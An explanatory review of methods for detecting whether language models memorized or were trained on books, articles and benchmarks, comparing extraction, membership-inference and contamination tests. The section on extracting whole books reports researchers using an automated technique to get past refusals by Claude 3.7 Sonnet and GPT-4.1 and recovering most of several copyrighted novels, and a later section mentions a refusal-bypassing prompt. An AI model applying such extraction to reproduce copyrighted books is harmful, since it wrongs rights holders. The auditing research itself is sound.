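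Exact matching missed more passages in larger models. In *The Great Gatsby*, Cooper and colleagues found 76 passages that Llama 2 7B would reproduce only with small changes, and 1,606 for Llama 2 70B. For 1,289 of the 1,606, the exact text had a probability of zero under this sampling method. Some differences were trivial. In one passage, the model added a space after a dash, and the near-copies had a total probability of 0.777. The researchers suggest that the model may have trained on several editions of the novel.

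This method needs the probabilities of the 40 most likely tokens at every step, which in practice usually means access to the weights.

### Whole books from commercial models

Auditors of commercial chatbots have to work from text alone. *Extracting books from production language models* reports how much of 13 books the researchers could recover this way in August and September 2025. Eleven of the books were in copyright in the United States. The researchers chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily, so the results are weak evidence about books in general.

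Researchers gave each model the first sentence or two of a book and asked it to continue word for word. If the model returned at least 60% of the expected text in one unbroken run, they kept asking for more, without supplying any further text from the book, until the model refused, marked the end of the book or used up the budget. This is much harder for the model than the coverage test, which supplies the actual opening of each passage.

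Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers used a known automated technique to get past the refusals. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Attempts needed to overcome refusals | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | $119.97 | 95.8% |
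| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 171 | $2.44 | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 52 | $8.16 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 | 4.0% |

The researchers also recovered more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most other attempts recovered 10% of the book or less. Extraction failed at the first step on all four models for *The Duchess War*, a self-published romance, and for a novel published in July 2025. The researchers included the 2025 novel as a control because none of the models could have trained on it.

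The rule for what counted as recovered text was strict. A program found the runs of words that the output shared with the book, joined runs separated by only a few words, and discarded any joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words. It also ignored text that came out in the wrong order. Even a small percentage can therefore represent a lot of copying. The 4.0% from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words, and the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 produced is about 3,700.

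The table does not show which models memorized more, because the researchers tuned the settings separately for each model and mostly reported the best run. GPT-4.1's figure is low partly because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. When the researchers started again from the opening of each later chapter and repeated refused requests, they found memorized text that the first run had missed.

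GPT-4.1 continued *A Game of Thrones*, but none of its output counted as recovered text. It wrote its own version of the opening scene, keeping the characters, the fight and the pale figures coming out of the trees. A test that gives credit for similar wording could easily score this version as evidence of memorization.

### Scoring continuations that are not copies

Models never reproduce most of their training text word for word, so several tests look for a weaker trace. These membership tests sample multiple continuations, measure how closely they resemble the real continuation, and return a score instead of a recovered passage.

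**SaMIA.** Kaneko, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling-based Pseudo-Likelihood for Membership Inference Attacks*, split the suspect text in half, give the model the first half and sample ten continuations. For each continuation they compute the share of the words in the true second half that also occur in it, a measure known as ROUGE-1. The SaMIA score is the average:

score = (1/m) × Σ ROUGE-1(continuation j, true second half), for m continuations

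A variant multiplies each continuation's share by its size after file compression, which lowers the score of repetitive output.

WikiMIA is a set of Wikipedia texts about events, in which the members come from pages created before 2017 and the non-members from pages created after 2023. SaMIA's average AUC on this set ranged from 0.60 for Llama 2 7B to 0.66 for OPT 6.7B, and the compression variant raised these to 0.62 and 0.71. On OPT, the basic version's AUC rose from 0.55 with 32-word texts to 0.80 with 256-word texts.

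Predictable text can get a high SaMIA score without being memorized, because the score counts words that anyone would use. Suppose an article's second half reads "the storm reached the coast on Monday", and the model writes "the storm hit the coast late on Tuesday". Five of the seven original words occur in the continuation, for a score of 0.71, even though the model got the day wrong and needed only the first half of the article to guess the rest. A longer continuation also contains more of the original words by chance. When Kaneko and colleagues instead measured the share of the continuation's words that occur in the original, the AUC on OPT fell from 0.66 to 0.51.

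Averaging can cause the opposite error by hiding memorization. If one continuation in ten is a perfect copy and the others are unrelated, the average score is low, even though that one copy is better evidence of memorization than any score. *Leak It* (2026) instead proposes scores based on the most extreme samples. It reports that some documents could be extracted even where membership scores did not beat a baseline that doesn't use the model. An auditor who runs SaMIA should at least read the best-matching continuation.

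Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DPDLLM*, score the target model's continuations with a second model instead of measuring word overlap. They first train this second model, GPT-2, on the suspect texts until it has memorized them, so that it gives high probabilities to continuations close to the original. On excerpts from books, the method's AUC was between 0.80 and 0.82. But they also need known members and non-members to train the classifier that makes the final decision, and auditors of closed models seldom have known members.

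**SimMIA.** In a long continuation, one early departure from the original changes everything after it. Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, avoid this by testing one word at a time:

1. Give the model the true text up to a given word and sample the next word many times.
2. Score each sampled word by how similar its meaning is to the true word, using lists of numbers that represent words, and average the scores. Call the result s.
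3. Repeat this with several known non-members placed in front of the text, and call the result s′.
4. Divide s′ by s for every word, average the ratios over the text and put a minus sign in front.

SimMIA score = −(1/L) × Σ (s′ᵢ / sᵢ), for the L words of the text

The test relies on the observation that putting unrelated text before a passage disturbs the model's predictions more for members than for non-members. If s falls from 0.9 to 0.6 for a member and from 0.7 to 0.65 for a non-member, the ratios of new to old are 0.67 and 0.93. Because of the minus sign, the member gets the higher score.

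On WikiMIA, SimMIA's AUC averaged 0.72 to 0.73 across four open models, compared with 0.58 to 0.66 for SaMIA. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* reports averages of 0.71 to 0.73 for SimMIA. Yi and Li also built a newer set for commercial models, with members from 2015 and 2016 and non-members from 2025. The table gives the AUCs, including for a simpler version of SimMIA that counts only exact word matches.

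| Model | SaMIA | SimMIA, exact words only | SimMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

At a 5% false-positive rate, SimMIA flagged 51% of the members for Claude and 21% for GPT-5-Chat. These rates are imprecise because the test used at most 120 non-members, 5% of which is only about six texts.

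A bigger problem is that the members are about a decade older than the non-members, so a test may only be distinguishing old text from new. SimMIA may be especially vulnerable because the passages placed in front come from the same recent pages as the non-members. Text about 2025 could help a model predict other text about 2025, which would raise the ratio for non-members without any memorization. Yi and Li's own experiments on 32-word texts fit this explanation, with an AUC of 0.78 when they used the non-member passages most similar to each text and 0.58 when they used the least similar.

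MIMIR is a harder benchmark, because it takes members and non-members from the same kinds of source within the Pile. With Pythia 6.9B, SaMIA's AUC was between 0.46 and 0.53 on five of the seven sources, which is close to guessing. SimMIA's AUC averaged 0.70, but ranged from 0.54 on Hacker News posts to 0.91 on mathematics problems. Both tests did poorly in a 2026 comparison covered in the section on changing the prompt.

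Dividing by s removes some, but not all, of the effect of predictability. A word that is easy to predict in both conditions has a ratio near 1. But a model can also easily continue a weather report that was not in its training data, because such reports follow a fixed format. After seven passages of unrelated news, the model may assign more probability to further news and predict the report less accurately, so the ratio falls as it would for a memorized text.

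SimMIA also needs about 6,200 samples to test a 32-word text, at 100 samples per word in each condition, while SaMIA needs ten continuations. Yi and Li reduced the number per word to ten for the commercial models. The test improves if the interface also returns the probabilities of the generated tokens. On GPT-4.1-mini, this raised the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94.

**CDD.** The name is short for contamination detection via output distribution, and Dong, Jiang and colleagues proposed the test in 2024 in *Generalization or Memorization*. It does not compare the answers with the true continuation at all. The auditor asks a benchmark question once with greedy decoding and many times with random sampling, then counts the edits between each sampled answer and the greedy one:

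score = sampled answers within a small edit distance of the greedy answer ÷ all sampled answers

A model tends to repeat an answer it has memorized but usually varies the wording of one it has to work out, so a high score is a sign of contamination. Yi and Li group CDD with SaMIA as tests that depend on surface wording and therefore generalize poorly across kinds of text.

CDD can give false positives on questions with only one natural answer. A model gives nearly the same reply every time it is asked for the capital of France, or for a line of code that adds two numbers, whether or not the question was in its training data. Later training as an assistant can make replies even more uniform. An auditor can check for this by writing new questions of the same type and difficulty and measuring how similar the model's answers to each one are.

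## Asking for a missing word or the original wording

A chatbot that refuses to recite a page of a novel will often still fill in a missing name or identify which of four versions of a paragraph is the original. The answers are only a word or a letter long, too short for most copying filters to catch. The model can also get them right by guessing, so the auditor needs to know how often it answers correctly about text that was not in its training data.

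### Restoring a character's name

Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, tested what OpenAI's models knew of 571 works of English fiction, using a task they call name cloze:

1. Find passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contain one person's name and no other names of any kind.
2. Replace the name with a blank, tell the model that it saw the passage in training, and require a one-word guess.
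3. Score the book by the share of 100 random passages for which the guess is right.

Running both models on every book cost about $400. One of the researchers tried the task using only the passages and got no names right. Always answering "Mary", the most common name, would have been right 0.6% of the time.

| | GPT-4 | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 98% | 82% |
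| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 76% | 43% |
| *1984* | 57% | 30% |
| *Fifty Shades of Grey* | 49% | 16% |
| Average of 95 bestsellers | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Average of 101 novels by Black authors | 1.7% | 1.1% |

The researchers could check one result against real training data. BERT, an older Google model, scored close to zero on nearly every book but got 13% on *Fifty Shades of Grey*. They found the novel in BookCorpus, one of BERT's training sets.

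A model can score high without having memorized each passage. If it identifies *Alice* from the style or the talking animals, it can answer "Alice" every time and usually be right. The score then measures familiarity with the book as a whole, so an auditor who cares about particular passages should mask the names of minor characters.

An auditor can run name cloze without labelled examples, but needs the model's score on similar novels that cannot have been in its training data to interpret a score of 3%.

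### Picking the original from four versions

*DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses multiple-choice questions. The auditor has another model write three paraphrases of a passage, then asks the target model which of the four versions comes word for word from the named book. Models tend to favor certain answer positions, so the auditor repeats the question with the options in all 24 orders. The book's score is the share of correct answers across all its passages and orders. The auditor compares this score with the average for books published after the model's training ended.

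The researchers tested 165 books, with an average of 34 passages each. The AUC for telling older bestsellers from books published in 2023 or later was between 0.90 and 0.97 on four open models. These figures somewhat overstate performance, because the researchers chose the threshold that best separated the same books they were scoring.

On Claude 2.1, a commercial model, the AUC was 0.95 with paraphrases by Claude 2.0 and 0.88 with paraphrases by ChatGPT. The researchers also compared DE-COP with other text-only tests by measuring accuracy on the older books. ChatGPT and Claude 2.1 scored 72% and 73% on DE-COP, 31% and 39% on the researchers' version of name cloze, and at most 8% when asked for a continuation. This comparison favors multiple choice, because random guessing gets a quarter of those questions right and almost none of the questions in the other tests.

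DE-COP needs some texts known to be outside the training data for its baseline, but it doesn't need any known to be in the training data. For models that reveal the probability of each answer, the researchers used another 30 unseen books to correct for the models' preference for certain answer positions.

### When 40 right answers out of 100 mean nothing

Suppose a model has to pick the original wording from four options for each of 100 passages from a suspect book, and it gets 40 right. If it were guessing at random, it would get about 25 right, and the chance of getting 40 or more would be about 1 in 1,500.

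The auditor then gives the same test to 100 passages from books published after the model's training, and the model picks the original for 35 of them. Evidently, it can spot some originals without relying on memory. The remaining gap of five percentage points might be due to memory, but its 95% margin of error is about 13 points either way. If the true gap is five points, the auditor would need nearly 1,500 passages of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting it. Asking about each passage with the answer choices in 24 different orders doesn't help much, because the 24 answers all concern the same passage.

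A reader can spot the original in several ways without having seen it before. Three paraphrases by one model may resemble each other more than they resemble the source, and paraphrases drop details. In the *Harry Potter* question that Duarte and colleagues print as an example, the detail that the brick to tap is "on the left" appears only in the original. Ten volunteers averaged just 34% on a sample of the questions. They did slightly better on the recent books, which the researchers offer as evidence that the paraphrases of the older books were no worse. But a language model may detect signs of machine writing that people miss.

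The baseline also rises as models improve. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) applied DE-COP to 34 technical books from O'Reilly Media, a company one of them runs. They tested free preview text and paywalled text separately.

| Model | Original picked in unseen books | AUC for paywalled text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31% | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57% | 0.56 |
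| GPT-4o | 78% | 0.82 |

GPT-4o picks the original more than three times as often as chance, even in books it cannot have trained on. Rosenblat and colleagues argue that this high baseline does not invalidate the test, because the AUC compares older and newer books within the same model. A model that was only good at recognizing human prose would do equally well on both and have an AUC of 0.5. They expect the test to fail on single paragraphs only when the baseline exceeds about 96%.

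The reply is sound, but it makes the result depend on the unseen books, and for GPT-4o there were only five of them, against 19 older ones. The 95% confidence interval for the AUC is therefore wide, from 0.60 to 0.96. The researchers also argue that a difference between old and new writing would have affected GPT-4o mini's results too, since it has the same training cutoff. But it might not have, because a smaller model may be worse at noticing such differences as well as at memorizing.

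### Naming the dataset

Benchmark questions are often too short for the standard 50-token test. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, instead tell the model which dataset an item comes from and whether it belongs to the training or the test portion. They give the model the first part of the item, with its label if it has one, and ask for the rest exactly as it appears in the dataset. They then repeat the request without naming the dataset.

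They tried two rules for calling a portion contaminated, using ten items from each portion. Under the first, the completions must overlap significantly more with the real text when the prompt names the dataset than when it doesn't. Under the second, GPT-4 compares each completion with the real text and must find at least one exact match or two near matches.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on both portions of seven datasets, for a total of 28 cases. The second rule agreed with human judges in 27 of them. The first rule agreed less often, and one version of it matched the judges in only seven of the 14 cases for GPT-3.5. The second rule indicated that GPT-4 had seen test or validation items from AG News, WNLI and XSum.

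The human judges read the same completions as GPT-4 and applied the same rule, so their agreement mainly shows that GPT-4 can recognize a match about as well as a person can. It is weak evidence of how often a match means contamination. A separate experiment provides better evidence. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on items from three datasets that it had shown no sign of having memorized, and it then reproduced at least one item exactly from each. This shows that the test can detect recent, deliberate contamination, but the experiment doesn't measure false positives.

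Naming the dataset in the prompt may improve a model's completions even when the model has not seen the items, although Golchin and Surdeanu argue that only contamination can explain such an improvement. In the first part of one of their WNLI examples, a dog chases a cat up a tree, and the next sentence is "It waited at the top." When the prompt named WNLI, GPT-4 continued with "The cat waited at the top", which exactly matched the second part of the item. The second part of a WNLI item typically repeats some of the first with a noun in place of the pronoun, so a model that knows this format could produce the match without having seen the item. The method needs no labelled examples, but an auditor should also try it on newly written items in the same format.

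This test still requires the model to recite, so a filter can block it. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Data Contamination Quiz*, replaced it with a multiple-choice quiz. One option is the original text, three are copies with a few words swapped for synonyms, and the fifth is "none". To measure the model's preference for certain positions, they first give it a quiz in which all four texts are altered. They then put the original in a position that the model rarely chose.

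Suppose the model chooses B for 10% of the items in the first quiz, and for 46% once B holds the original. The upper estimate of contamination is 46%. The lower one subtracts the choices that position alone would explain:

(0.46 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.40

This corrects for a bias toward answering B but not for a bias toward natural English. In one item, the original text says that a hotel chain "has announced it is investing £35m", and an altered version says it "has revealed it is allocating £35m". A model could choose the first because it reads better, even if it had not memorized the text.

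### Masking the words that are hardest to guess

Character names work well in name cloze because they are usually hard to guess from context, but news articles and exam questions have no characters. In *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025), Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues look for other words that are equally hard to guess. For example, if "radar" were removed from a sentence about two people who "sat perfectly still with our radar humming", few readers would guess it.

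1. A small model, BERT, estimates how probable each word is in its context. The auditor keeps up to ten words that are either very improbable (a log-probability below −12, or about 1 in 160,000 if the logarithm is natural) or outside BERT's 2,000 likeliest choices.
2. As an optional filter, other small models try to fill each blank, and the auditor drops any word they get right.
3. The auditor masks the remaining words one at a time and asks the target model for each.
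4. In fiction, an excerpt counts as memorized if the model restores at least two words, since one could be luck.

Probability and rank can select different words. If BERT gives almost all the probability to one word, its second choice is improbable but still easy to guess, so only the probability measure would select it.

The researchers tested 8,000 book excerpts, about half from popular older books and the rest from books published in 2023. In the table, precision is the share of flagged excerpts that came from the older books, and recall is the share of older-book excerpts that the test flagged.

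| Test | GPT-3.5 precision | GPT-3.5 recall | GPT-4 precision | GPT-4 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue from the first 50 words | 53.3% | 69.7% | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Restore character names | 83.1% | 47.2% | 82.2% | 75.3% |
| Restore improbable words | 75.8% | 11.7% | 81.9% | 61.8% |
| Restore low-ranked words | 73.5% | 10.5% | 82.6% | 63.9% |

Asking the model to restore words is much more precise than asking it for a continuation, and on GPT-4 the new method does about as well as the one based on character names, without needing any names. But a precision of 82.6% on this evenly split set implies a false-positive rate of about 13%. If only one excerpt in ten were in the training data, nearly two thirds of the flagged excerpts would be false positives.

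The method works best on large models. Llama 2 70B restored about seven times as many of the hard words as the 7B version. The method also uses fewer tokens than DE-COP, sending about 2,500 to the model for a 128-token passage, compared with about 12,300 for DE-COP's 24 orderings. On 600 excerpts tested on GPT-3.5, masking character names had a precision of 85%, compared with 58% for DE-COP, although DE-COP had to work without book titles or averaging over whole books.

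Results outside fiction were weaker. The researchers compared 100 CNN articles from 2023 with 100 articles that the New York Times had submitted in its lawsuit as examples of copying. By May 2024, GPT-4 no longer recited the Times articles. Low-ranked words flagged 44 of the Times articles and 24 of the CNN ones. With the filter, the counts fell to 14 and 6, and chance could explain the remaining difference between the two sets.

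The filter was more useful in a controlled test on GPQA, a set of science questions published after GPT-3.5's training cutoff. When ChatGPT chose the words to mask, as in an earlier method, GPT-3.5 restored 39% of them before it was trained on the questions and 89% afterwards. For improbable words that had passed the filter, it restored 7% before and 85% afterwards, so nearly all its correct answers after training required memory.

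Even so, the filter cannot catch every guessable word. The researchers report slight evidence that GPT-4 was trained on ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark, but one of the words it restored was "photosynthesis" in "Which of these is produced during …?" Someone who knows basic biology might guess that word without having seen the question.

Ravichander and colleagues set the thresholds using 1,870 labelled excerpts from the same book collection as the test data. An auditor can reuse those thresholds, but should recheck the false-positive rate on unseen text of the kind being audited.

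### Learning the pattern from examples

The auditor has to design a question for each of these tests. Hu, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Pre-training Text in Black-box LLMs*, propose VeilProbe, which learns from examples how a model responds to text it has seen. VeilProbe needs longer outputs than the other tests, but those outputs don't have to match the original text.

1. Give the target model the suspect text and collect three continuations of up to 512 tokens, without any instructions.
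2. Use small open models to find the 10% of tokens that most influence a continuation. Replace them with synonyms and collect continuations of the altered text.
3. Train a separate small model to predict the target's continuation from the text. Its internal numbers for each text serve as a description of how the target responds.
4. Subtract the numbers for the altered text from those for the original, and keep the differences that vary significantly between known members and known non-members.
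5. Train a classifier that finds a typical point for each group. A suspect text gets a high score if its numbers lie closer to the members' point.

Hu and colleagues used about 50 labelled texts per dataset. With only ten, the AUC was still roughly 0.8 to 0.9. The table compares VeilProbe with the two older tests on single passages from three collections whose members are older than their non-members.

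| Texts and target model | Name cloze | DE-COP | VeilProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia events, Pythia 6.9B | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Books, ChatGPT | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Research papers, Claude 2.1 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.90 |

These results are surprisingly good for a method that uses only text. On the Wikipedia texts, eight tests that used Pythia's token probabilities reached an AUC of at most 0.70. VeilProbe's training on labelled examples may explain some of its advantage. But the numbers it learns from also describe the suspect text itself, so its classifier could be learning to tell old subjects from new ones. An auditor can check this by replacing the target's continuations with those of a model that trained on neither group. If the AUC stays high, the classifier isn't detecting memorization.

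The labelled examples are also hard to get for a closed model. Hu and colleagues suggest using famous books and papers as members and writers' unpublished manuscripts as non-members, but a classifier trained on those could learn to detect whether a text is famous rather than whether it was in the training data.

### Other reasons for right and wrong answers

A book's fame affects the results of all these tests. Chang and colleagues searched the web for random ten-word strings from each book and compared the number of results with GPT-4's name-cloze score. The correlation on Google was 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later ones. Many of the strings from copyrighted books appeared on Goodreads, in study guides and on flashcard sites. *OWL* (2025) similarly reports high scores on *Alice in Wonderland* and *Of Mice and Men* and scores near zero on less prominent works.

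A model that learned a passage from a study guide quoting it has still memorized the passage, but this doesn't show that the developer had the whole book. A plot summary is a bigger problem because it can give the model a character's name without any of the book's wording. Multiple-choice tests are less affected because all four versions of the passage have the same plot and names. Using paywalled text also helps because fewer websites quote it, although Rosenblat and colleagues found all the books they tested in the pirate library LibGen.

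A model can also fail because it can't follow the instructions. Duarte and colleagues found that DE-COP did worse on Llama 2 70B with 256-token passages, perhaps because four options then take up about 1,000 tokens. An auditor should first try the prompt on a text the model has certainly memorized, and should report blank or invalid answers separately, because counting blanks as wrong makes a model that can't follow the instructions look like one that has memorized nothing.

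Position preference has the most complete remedy, which is to ask each question with the answer options in all 24 orders. Claude 2.1's accuracy on the same 34 *Harry Potter* passages changed when the researchers swapped options A and C, but a model that always answers "A" scores exactly 25% when every order is used. The repeated questions take time, and testing one book on ChatGPT took 331 seconds with DE-COP, compared with 17 seconds with name cloze.

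### The April 2026 evaluation

Most of these tests did well on famous books. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues, 2026) tried name cloze, DE-COP and plain continuation on less familiar text. The dataset had one passage from each of about 200 research papers, half from late 2020 and half published after the models' training cutoffs, and about 200 Wikipedia articles, each in a 2020 and a 2025 version. Across six models, the three tests had AUCs between 0.42 and 0.56.

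The table gives the share of research-paper passages for which each model answered correctly.

| Model | DE-COP, older papers | DE-COP, unseen papers | Name cloze, older papers | Name cloze, unseen papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22% | 26% | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% | 61% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92% | 82% | 64% | 60% |

The newer models did much better on both tasks, but they improved almost as much on papers they could not have seen. Llama 3.1 70B left about 20% of the DE-COP questions unanswered, mostly different ones in each run. GPT-4o refused the original request for a continuation and offered a summary instead, so the researchers had to use a prompt designed to get around refusals. Even with that prompt, asking for a continuation detected almost nothing.

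Janicki and colleagues' evaluation assumed that the older texts were in the training data, and any that were not would pull the AUC toward 0.5. The Wikipedia comparison is particularly hard to interpret because a 2025 version may be nearly identical to the 2020 one and so count as the same text. The name-cloze passages could also contain other names, which the original test excludes because they make guessing easier.

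Hu and colleagues also judged each passage separately, whereas DE-COP averages over a whole document. This explains much of the gap between their results and the earlier ones. They measured an AUC of 0.58 for DE-COP on single passages from a collection of research papers, using Claude 2.1, while Duarte and colleagues measured 0.91 on whole papers from the same collection with the same model. The collection has about 31 passages per paper. If the passages' scores vary independently and follow a bell curve, averaging 31 of them would raise an AUC of 0.58 to about 0.88.

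An auditor with a whole book can therefore get useful evidence from a test that is nearly worthless on a single paragraph. But averaging amplifies any consistent difference between the two groups, whatever its cause. If paraphrases of older papers are slightly easier to spot, averaging over 31 passages will make that look like memorization too.

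## Changing the prompt and measuring how the answer changes

Most of the tests so far compare a suspect text's score with the scores of other texts, so a difference in difficulty between the texts can look like memorization. An auditor can avoid part of this problem by asking the model about the same passage twice, changing the prompt the second time, and measuring how much the answer changes. Researchers have tried damaging the passage slightly, and also leaving it intact and putting related text in front of it.

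### Damaging the text a little

In *Memorization or Interpolation?*, Djiré, Kaboré and colleagues (2025) built a test called PEARL on the perturbation sensitivity hypothesis, which holds that when the input changes slightly, a model's performance should drop sharply if it has memorized the text but decline gradually if it relies on general patterns. As an illustration, they asked GPT-4o to complete a speech from Shakespeare's *Cymbeline* and a July 2024 BBC report about a humpback whale near Jersey. The Shakespeare completion got abruptly worse once the alterations passed 2%, while the whale completion got worse at a steady rate.

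PEARL works as follows:

1. Split the text into an opening and an ending.
2. Damage the opening by flipping bits. A computer stores the letter "a" as 01100001, and changing one of those digits can turn it into "c" or "A". Make versions at six intensities, from 0 (no change) to 5.
3. Ask the model to complete each version ten times.
4. Compare each completion with the true ending and average the ten results.
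5. Find the largest drop in this average from one intensity to the next. This is the text's sensitivity.
6. Call the text memorized if its sensitivity exceeds a threshold.

The comparison in step 4 uses a file-compression program. Two similar texts compress better together than apart, because the program can reuse parts of one when it stores the other. The normalized compression distance turns this into a number that is near 0 for identical texts and near 1 for unrelated ones.

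Suppose an auditor tests two invented passages and converts the distances into similarities by subtracting them from 1.

| Intensity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Passage B | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

At a threshold of 0.2, PEARL flags passage A and not passage B, although both end up at the same similarity.

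The paper prints the formula for sensitivity as

sensitivity = max over j of [m(j) − m(j+1)]

and defines m as the average distance from the true ending. With that definition the test fails. Passage A's distances are 0.18, 0.22, 0.69, 0.72, 0.75 and 0.76, so every difference in the formula is negative and the largest is −0.01. The formula works only if m measures similarity. The values that Djiré and colleagues publish for GPT-4o fit this reading, because m is usually highest, or nearly so, for the undamaged text.

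Those values are also noisy. For one programming problem, m fell from 0.71 to 0.24 over the first two intensities, rose to 0.76 at the third, and fell again to 0.30, so a more damaged prompt gave a better answer than a less damaged one. PEARL makes only one damaged version at each intensity, so the result depends on where the flipped bits land, and asking ten times about the same version does not average this out. An auditor who repeats the test should make several versions at each intensity.

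### The check on Pythia

To test whether PEARL detects memorization, Djiré and colleagues took 1,000 random samples from the Pile, which Pythia had trained on, and trained Pythia 410M on them for up to ten more rounds to make sure it had memorized them. For comparison, they used 1,000 samples from RefinedWeb, which they treat as separate from the Pile. A threshold of 0.2 gave a false-positive rate of 4%.

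After ten rounds of training, PEARL flagged over 20% of the Pile samples and about 2% of the RefinedWeb samples. The Pile share had grown with each round, while the RefinedWeb share had stayed low. PEARL also flagged more samples for larger models, with 110 for Pythia 410M, 171 for Pythia 1.4B and 259 for Pythia 6.9B.

This is good evidence that the score responds to heavy repetition, but much weaker evidence about ordinary training text, which a model may see only once among billions of other passages. The researchers also had no separate record of which Pile samples the model had memorized, so the experiment does not measure PEARL's detection rate. They compared PEARL with a test that uses the model's weights and counts a text as memorized if a prompt shorter than the text can produce it. Of 100 famous quotations, PEARL flagged 16 and the other test flagged 15, including about half of PEARL's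 16. Two unrelated tests would both flag only two or three of the same quotations by chance, so these tests do detect something in common, but they disagree about many individual texts.

### What PEARL flagged in GPT-4o

Djiré and colleagues then tested GPT-4o on 100 samples from each of several sources. HumanEval is a set of Python problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The researchers chose the thresholds using LBPP, a set of Python problems that appeared in July 2024, after GPT-4o's release.

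| Source | Flagged at 0.14 | Flagged at 0.24 | Flagged at 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 60 | 30 | 23 |
| The Bible | 42 | 3 | 2 |
| The New York Times | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The HumanEval result is the strongest of these. Even at the strictest threshold, PEARL flagged 23 HumanEval problems, compared with two from LBPP. One of those two would not have been flagged if the researchers had counted only drops in similarity, because its published sensitivity matches a rise. However, LBPP is deliberately harder than HumanEval. A model that already completes a problem badly has little performance to lose, so some of the gap may come from difficulty.

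The other rows are hard to interpret. A small change in the threshold reduces the Bible count from 42 to 3, and the researchers set that threshold on computer code. Nobody knows the false-positive rate for seventeenth-century English or for news. At a threshold of 0.29, PEARL flagged as many control problems as Bible passages.

The one Times sample flagged at 0.24 is probably a false positive. It is a list of video headlines, including one about the April 2024 fire at Copenhagen's old stock exchange, which happened after the October 2023 knowledge cutoff OpenAI gives for GPT-4o. Most of the headlines appear twice in a row, so a model can continue the list by copying from the prompt, and a few flipped bits could easily disrupt the copying. A sharp drop can therefore also occur when the model depends on the prompt's exact wording for a reason other than memorization.

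The signal largely vanished when Djiré and colleagues asked GPT-4o to summarize the samples instead of completing them. They compared the model's summaries of the damaged texts with its summary of the undamaged text, and only six of the samples flagged in the completion test were still flagged. A summary depends on what the input says, and a reader can understand a text with a few wrong letters. PEARL therefore needs a task in which the model has to supply text that is not in the prompt.

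### Other reasons for a sudden drop

In a follow-up, *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) applied the same measure to eight open code models and 19 benchmarks. They paraphrased written instructions and renamed variables in code instead of flipping bits. These changes keep the meaning, so a programmer should be able to solve the altered problem just as well.

StarCoder had a sensitivity of about 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems, while most models stayed below 0.4 on most of the code-writing benchmarks. The researchers list both APPS and CodeContest, a set of competition problems, among StarCoder's training data, so the method appears to succeed on APPS but not on CodeContest, where StarCoder's sensitivity was much lower.

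The type of task had a large effect on sensitivity across all the models. Median sensitivities were below 0.3 for summarizing code and between 0.4 and 0.7 for writing tests. An auditor who compared a code-summarizing benchmark with a test-writing benchmark would find a large difference even if the model had memorized neither.

Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that high sensitivity may reflect a gap in knowledge rather than memorization. A model that has learned a type of problem poorly may solve a problem in its usual wording and fail when the wording changes, even if that problem was not in its training data. PEARL cannot distinguish the two, because in both cases the model does well on the original and badly on the altered version.

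Low sensitivity is ambiguous too. Defects4J, a widely used collection of real software bugs, scored between 0.2 and 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for other repair benchmarks. CVEFixes, a collection of security fixes, scored below 0.1 on every model. Many researchers suspect that both are in the training data of code models, and the follow-up treats the low scores as evidence that the models may be generalizing. But it also suggests that a model that has seen very many copies of an item may learn to tolerate noise around it, so its performance would drop only after larger changes. In that case, PEARL would miss the most heavily repeated items. A model that gives the same answer to every question would also have a sensitivity of zero, whether the answer was right or wrong.

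*Beyond Frequency* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) altered the first 32 tokens of Pile passages and measured how much of the next 32 the Pythia models still produced. With 30 tokens replaced, Pythia 12B's score fell by 0.6 for memorized passages and by only 0.01 for the others. This fits the hypothesis but is a weak test of it, because replacing 30 of 32 tokens is not a slight change and the other passages' scores were already too low to fall far.

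Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, began by predicting that memorization would instead make a model's answers more robust, because a model should recognize a benchmark question it has memorized even when words are missing. They tested eight language models on questions that ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. After they removed all the nouns, the models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, an older benchmark, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool strong models.

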